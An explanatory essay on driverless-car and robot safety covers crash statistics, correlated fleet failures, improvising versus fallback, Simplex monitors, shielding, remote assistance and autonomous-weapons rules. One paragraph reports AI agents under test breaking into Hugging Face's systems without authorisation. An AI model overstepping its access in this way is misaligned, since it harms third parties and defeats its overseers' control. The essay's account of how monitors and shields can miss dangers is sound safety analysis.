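Outside checks of Waymo's safety are limited. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. That confirms an improvement but doesn't compare the cars with human drivers. In 2024 researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. Claims are better evidence than Waymo's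 own crash counts because they come from people outside the company, but Waymo staff helped to write the study.

The percentages are also based on few crashes. If human drivers would have had 34 serious crashes over 170 million miles and driverless cars had three, the reduction would be 91%. But chance could easily have changed that count of three. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 74% to 98%. Even 74% would be a large improvement. Deaths are too rare to compare usefully, because American roads have about 1.2 per 100 million miles, or about two in 170 million.

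Driverless cars can have a good crash record despite all the recalls, partly because many of the failures hurt nobody. The car in the flood was empty, and the cars in the closed lanes in the autumn hit nothing. Crash statistics also don't count a Waymo delaying an ambulance, even if the patient dies.

Averages can also hide poor performance in rare situations, since nearly all the miles come from conditions that resemble the training data. Suppose a driverless car crashes only 5% as often as a person in ordinary conditions but 20 times as often in unusual ones, and that unusual conditions make up one mile in 1,000. If a person's crash rate is the same in both, the car's overall rate compared with a person's is:

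0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.07

Suppose a driverless car crashes 0.05 times as often as a person in ordinary conditions and 20 times as often in unusual ones. If one mile in a thousand were unusual, the car would have 93% fewer crashes overall, close to what Waymo reports. In a disaster that made one mile in ten unusual, it would crash about twice as often as a person (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 20 ≈ 2). The assumed rates are invented, and real driverless cars may be safer than people even in unusual conditions. Finding out would require counting how often cars and people each meet closed lanes, floods and emergency scenes, and how often each copes.

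### The same mistake in thousands of cars

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting other road users' movements. Its cars already had features to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car that had recognised a stopped school bus and correctly begun to wait was obstructing it. The rule against obstructing buses then overrode the rule meant to protect children, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 cars.

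Cars that run the same software tend to fail together, whereas a human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to 3,000 others overnight. Failures are *correlated* when one of them makes others more likely. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet a situation in which each has a 1% chance of going wrong. If they fail independently, about ten will go wrong, and rarely more than 20. If 1,000 cars respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none will go wrong and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is ten in both cases, but a city can cope with ten stopped cars far more easily than with 1,000.

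Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of cars, *p* the chance that each fails and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how widely the number varies. With 1,000 cars and *p* = 0.01, it is about 3 when ρ is 0, about 32 when ρ is 0.1, and about 99 when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes very bad days much more likely.

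Seven of the construction-zone incidents happened on one day and five on another. This clustering would be expected if the failures were correlated, though the cars may also have been passing the same closures. Cars with the same software don't always fail together, because they receive different images. In the blackout, some Waymos crossed dark signals while others stood still.

A fleet with shared software can also be corrected much faster than the same number of human drivers could be retrained. After the first known school-bus incident, on 22 September 2025, Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

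Waymo's update may not have fixed the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five more violations afterward. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the update, according to The Straits Times.

In early December 2026, Waymo was still expanding in cities despite its suspension from freeways. It opened its service to teenagers in six more cities and was operating in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The November recalls covered 46% more cars than the school-bus recall a year earlier, so a faulty release could now affect many more cars before anyone noticed. Waymo reduces this risk by releasing new software in stages, but the school-bus fault was discovered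 only after the August release had reached most of the fleet.

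## When safety is at stake, should a machine be predictable or inventive?

Engineers can test a driverless car's fallback, such as pulling over, thousands of times, on wet roads, with a flat tyre or with a camera covered. They still can't know whether pulling over will be right in a situation nobody has thought of. An improvised action may suit that situation much better, but nobody can test it beforehand, because the car only comes up with it during the emergency.

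Suppose a robot can't continue its task and must either stop or try something it has just devised. Stopping causes a loss of 2, in units that combine harm and delay. A successful improvisation causes a loss of 0 and a failed one a loss of 20. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected loss from improvising is 20 × (1 − *p*). That is below 2 only if *p* is above 0.9, so a plan that works 80% of the time, with an expected loss of 4, is worse than stopping.

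Now suppose that stopping does 15 units of harm, because the robot is blocking a corridor that firefighters need. Improvising is better when 20 × (1 − *p*) is below 15, so when *p* is above 0.25. The plan with an 80% chance of working is now much better than stopping. In general, if stopping does S units of harm and a failed improvisation does F, the robot should improvise when *p* is above 1 − S/F.

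The robot has to estimate *p*, and it may be wrong. Suppose it estimates 95% when the true chance is 80%. If stopping carries a loss of 2, the robot will improvise because it expects a loss of 1, but the true expected loss is 4. If stopping carries a loss of 15, the same mistake is harmless, because improvising is the better choice at either probability. The robot can also misjudge the loss from stopping. A car that doesn't recognise the ambulance behind it may put that loss at 2 when it is 15, and reject a plan it should have tried.

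A robot that thinks of many plans is more likely to overestimate the one it chooses. Suppose it has ten plans, each with a true 80% chance of success, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 12 points too high or too low. The estimates are right on average, but the chance that the robot rates at least one plan at 92% is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. It will therefore almost always find a plan that seems to clear a 90% threshold, although none does.

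Engineers can check for this by running many simulated emergencies, collecting the plans the robot rated about 95% likely to work, and counting how many did. That tests the robot's judgement without testing any particular plan in advance. The result applies to a real emergency only if the simulated ones were similar enough.

### When every prepared action is bad

The case for inventiveness is clearest when not improvising would be about as bad as improvising and failing, as it was for the crew of United 232. If the two losses, S and F, are equal, the minimum chance of success that justifies improvising, 1 − S/F, is zero. Any plan with some chance of success is then worth trying, and a designer who forbids the robot to improvise makes the loss certain.

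Some machines reach this point sooner than others. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a complete landing, like the one Autoland performs. If damage or distance puts every airport out of reach, that fallback is useless too.

But a failed improvisation may hurt people whom the fallback would not have harmed. If a robot carrying a patient out of a hospital could bring down a ceiling on twenty others, the harm from failure might be 100 instead of 20. If the harm from stopping is 15, the plan would need a more than 85% chance of success. The patient might reasonably accept worse odds, but the twenty others have no reason to.

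A robot that may improvise in desperate situations also has to recognise them. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, stopping leads to 2 units of harm in each of 990 ordinary cases and 15 in each of ten desperate ones, and that improvised plans always have an 80% chance of success, with an expected harm of 4. If the robot always stops, the total harm is 990 × 2 + 10 × 15 = 2,130. If it improvises in exactly the ten desperate cases, the expected total is 990 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 2,020, which is 110 lower. But each time it mistakes an ordinary case for a desperate one, it adds 2 to the expected total, so 55 such mistakes, or 5.6% of the ordinary cases, would cancel the benefit. If only one case in 1,000 were desperate, mistakes in about 0.6% of the others would cancel it.

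The numbers are invented, but any robot that rarely meets a desperate case has this problem. Its designers can reduce the problem by letting the robot improvise only under certain conditions, which they can set in several ways.

### A monitor with a simple fallback

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor lets a complex policy run a machine until it becomes unsafe to continue, and then hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a version for machines that contain neural networks. It works like this:

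1. The learned policy reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor checks the state of the machine, for example its speed and its distance from obstacles.
3. If the state is safe, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it isn't, the monitor disconnects the policy and uses the simple controller, which typically brings the machine to a halt.
5. When the danger has passed, the monitor can reconnect the policy.

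The original design had no fifth step. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the simple controller traditionally kept control for good, and they add a way to switch back.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not do the policy's job. Engineers can therefore verify a few hundred lines of braking code instead of a network with billions of parameters.

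The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the policy could drive the car another 2 metres between checks and accelerate it to 20.3 metres per second, from which stopping takes 25.8 metres. So the monitor must take over whenever an obstacle is less than about 28 metres ahead, regardless of what the policy was about to do or why.

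This guarantee can fail if its assumptions are wrong. On ice, the same car might brake at 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. A monitor designed for a dry road would take over more than 70 metres too late. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor won't take over at all.

Monitoring is harder in traffic because the obstacles move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the main challenge in the design. Its monitor calculates every position the car could reach within a short time, and takes over if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. The car would hardly move in a busy street if the monitor allowed for everything other drivers could do, but the monitor would miss some dangers if it assumed they would all drive sensibly. Nesti and colleagues add that such calculations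 can take too much memory and processing power for a system with strict deadlines.

Nesti and colleagues also warn that a machine can become unstable if it keeps switching between its two controllers. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds. For example, a monitor might take over at 28 metres and hand control back only when the road is clear for 40. They tested their design on a pendulum that must stay upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The fallback helped prevent failures that the learned controller would have caused, though both systems are far simpler than a car in a city.

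A fallback can be complex if the machine can check it while operating. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related arrangement in which a machine can return at any time to the last safe path it calculated.

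These methods allow some inventiveness, because a policy can try any action that leaves the machine a verified way back to safety. But verifying this requires a good model of what will happen next. Engineers have such models for aircraft in flight, but not for the floor of a burning building.

Better monitoring of speed and distance would not have helped in the cases where driverless cars did harm by switching to their fallback behaviour. Cruise's taxi moved slowly to the kerb, and most of the Waymos in the San Francisco blackout were standing still. A monitor that checks only for collisions counts a stationary car as safe, even with a fire engine waiting behind it. Engineers could add a detector for unfamiliar situations, but it would have the weaknesses of all such detectors and would still hand control to the same fallback.

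### Inventive plans within fixed limits

Designers can also leave the policy in control and block only certain actions, which engineers call *shielding*. A shield might let a robot arm move freely but limit it to 25 centimetres per second when someone is near. If the policy selects a speed of 40, the shield reduces it to 25 or rejects the action and has the policy select another.

Shielding can let people predict which outcomes a machine will avoid, even when they can't predict exactly what it will do. Nobody can say how the arm will open a jammed cupboard, but the people in the room know that it won't hit them at high speed. Much of the conflict between predictability and inventiveness disappears if designers can state the outcomes they want to exclude.

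Engineers can set limits on speed, force and position, which a sensor can measure, but a limit such as "don't make the fire worse" is much harder to write. A robot might keep to every numerical limit and still open the wrong door. Several permitted actions may also add up to a forbidden result, as when a robot moves ten chairs, one at a time, until they block an exit. A shield that checks only the next movement would allow every one of those moves.

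A limit can also exclude the only good action. For example, a cleaning robot should normally never break a window, but it may need to if the room fills with smoke. The designers could add an exception for fires, but the robot would then have to recognise a fire, and someone would still have to think of other exceptions. The best limits therefore describe harm as directly as the robot's sensors allow. A limit on how hard the robot may touch a person remains reasonable in nearly every emergency, unlike a list of objects it may not damage.

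An inventive system may also find an action that its designers did not authorise and failed to block. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without authorisation. A limit is therefore much more reliable if it works independently of the system it restrains. For example, a spring that cannot push harder than 50 newtons is a better safeguard than an instruction to push gently.

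### Asking a person

If a machine can neither continue nor choose a good fallback, it can ask a person who may be able to improvise. Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistants for this purpose. The assistants answer questions and approve or suggest a course of action, but they generally don't steer the cars.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how they used remote assistants. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. This makes it hard to judge the cars' record in unusual situations, because outsiders can't tell how many of the successes depended on human help.

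Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 taxis, and a team this small can fall behind when many taxis request help at once, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

Distance delays communication between a car and its remote assistant. The companies that answered reported average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 7.5 metres before an answer could arrive, even if the assistant replied instantly. This hardly matters if the car has already stopped, but the car has to respond by itself if something falls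 off a lorry in front of it.

Markey's office also objected that Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines, about half the total, to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. These assistants may therefore have less experience of American road rules. Tesla was unusual in letting its assistants drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

All the companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB's investigation of a school bus incident casts doubt on this. A Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed the bus while its stop sign was out.

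A car can reject some bad advice. For example, it can detect a cyclist and refuse to drive into her, even though it may not know whether a blocked lane will reopen. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer to its own question, because it asks only when it can't work out the answer. The advice about the bus was apparently a wrong answer to such a question.

Remote help also depends on the network, which an emergency may cut off. Several companies told Markey that a car that loses contact will typically pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. The car then has only this fallback, because the remote helper can no longer improvise for it.

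Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, but he accepted that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that NHTSA opened a public docket in July on new guidance that covers remote assistance. Fischer also describes a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline for emergency services, with a 30-second response standard. The bill would also let officials order driverless cars to keep out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have to comply within two minutes. A fire chief who knows about a gas leak, for example, wouldn't have to wait for the cars to detect it.

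### Standards for unknown hazards

Two voluntary standards describe what developers of driverless cars should do about hazards they haven't yet thought of. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes the side of a white lorry for the sky.

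The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance by driving in varied conditions, generating random simulations and studying incidents. Once they find an unknown hazard, they can reduce its risk too. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

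In its July letter about emergency scenes, NHTSA called the cars' failures a "functional insufficiency", a term that also appears in ISO 21448. The word "insufficiency" implies that the design is at fault.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. The standard lists many topics the argument must cover, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a road test. Developers also have to keep checking their assumptions once the vehicle is in use. If a developer assumed that a stopped car would get remote help within a minute, and cars then wait for ten, the developer has to revise the safety case.

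Engineers can't list unknown hazards, but they can sometimes estimate how often new ones will appear. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this, which he credited to Turing. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 surprising events, and 200 of them were each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 200 / 10,000, or 2%. The estimate depends on how engineers sort events into kinds, and it assumes that the next event will come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new kind will be.

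Neither standard requires a car to be inventive or its designers to foresee every action. A company could in principle make a safety case for a car that improvises, but it would need evidence that the improvised actions rarely do harm across situations varied enough to represent those the car will meet. Collecting that evidence would be much harder than testing a fallback.

NHTSA's planned national standard may be more specific. According to Fischer, the agency is developing it in a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards group.

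### Rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have argued about predictability most explicitly in relation to weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. But the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Commanders can't properly make these judgements unless they can foresee a weapon's effects.

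The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. One of its officials stressed in a report by Al-Monitor (2026) that it isn't seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on those that are unpredictable or target people directly. For the rest, it calls for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

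These limits would make a weapon's effects easier to predict without anyone having to predict its software. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends allowing such weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while. A warship stays military, but the bus may be a lawful target when somebody activates the weapon and carry only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

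The ICRC puts too much emphasis on non-determinism when it argues that AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", particularly if the AI is non-deterministic. The effects of a weapon that chose at random between two isolated radar stations would be easy to foresee. A fully deterministic weapon could be far more dangerous if nobody knew how its software would classify a tractor. The draft treaty text that the ICRC supported in August was more exact, because it prohibited weapons whose *effects* users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

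The case for predictable weapons applies only partly to rescue robots. When a weapon might be about to hit civilians, holding fire usually does much less harm than a mistake, so the required chance of success is close to 100%. One exception is a warship with a missile approaching. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A rescue robot is more often in the ship's position, because people may die if it does nothing.

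US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, sets the country's rules for autonomous weapons. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* gives its central requirement as an appropriate level of human judgement by commanders and operators over the use of these weapons. The 2023 text also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon will function as its users expect, even against opponents who adapt. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing, the same two fallbacks that driverless cars use.

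The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and American military doctrine may be moving further from such a requirement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of the targeting doctrine approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

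The August draft at the United Nations talks in Geneva also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 5 September 2026, the experts adopted a final text without any of these requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, adds that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

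The final text still affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Since those laws prohibit indiscriminate attacks, weapons must still be predictable to some degree. But a state that wants to use a doubtful weapon can more easily claim to comply with a general rule than with an explicit requirement to show that the weapon is predictable.

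On 21 November, the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be legally binding, although 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.
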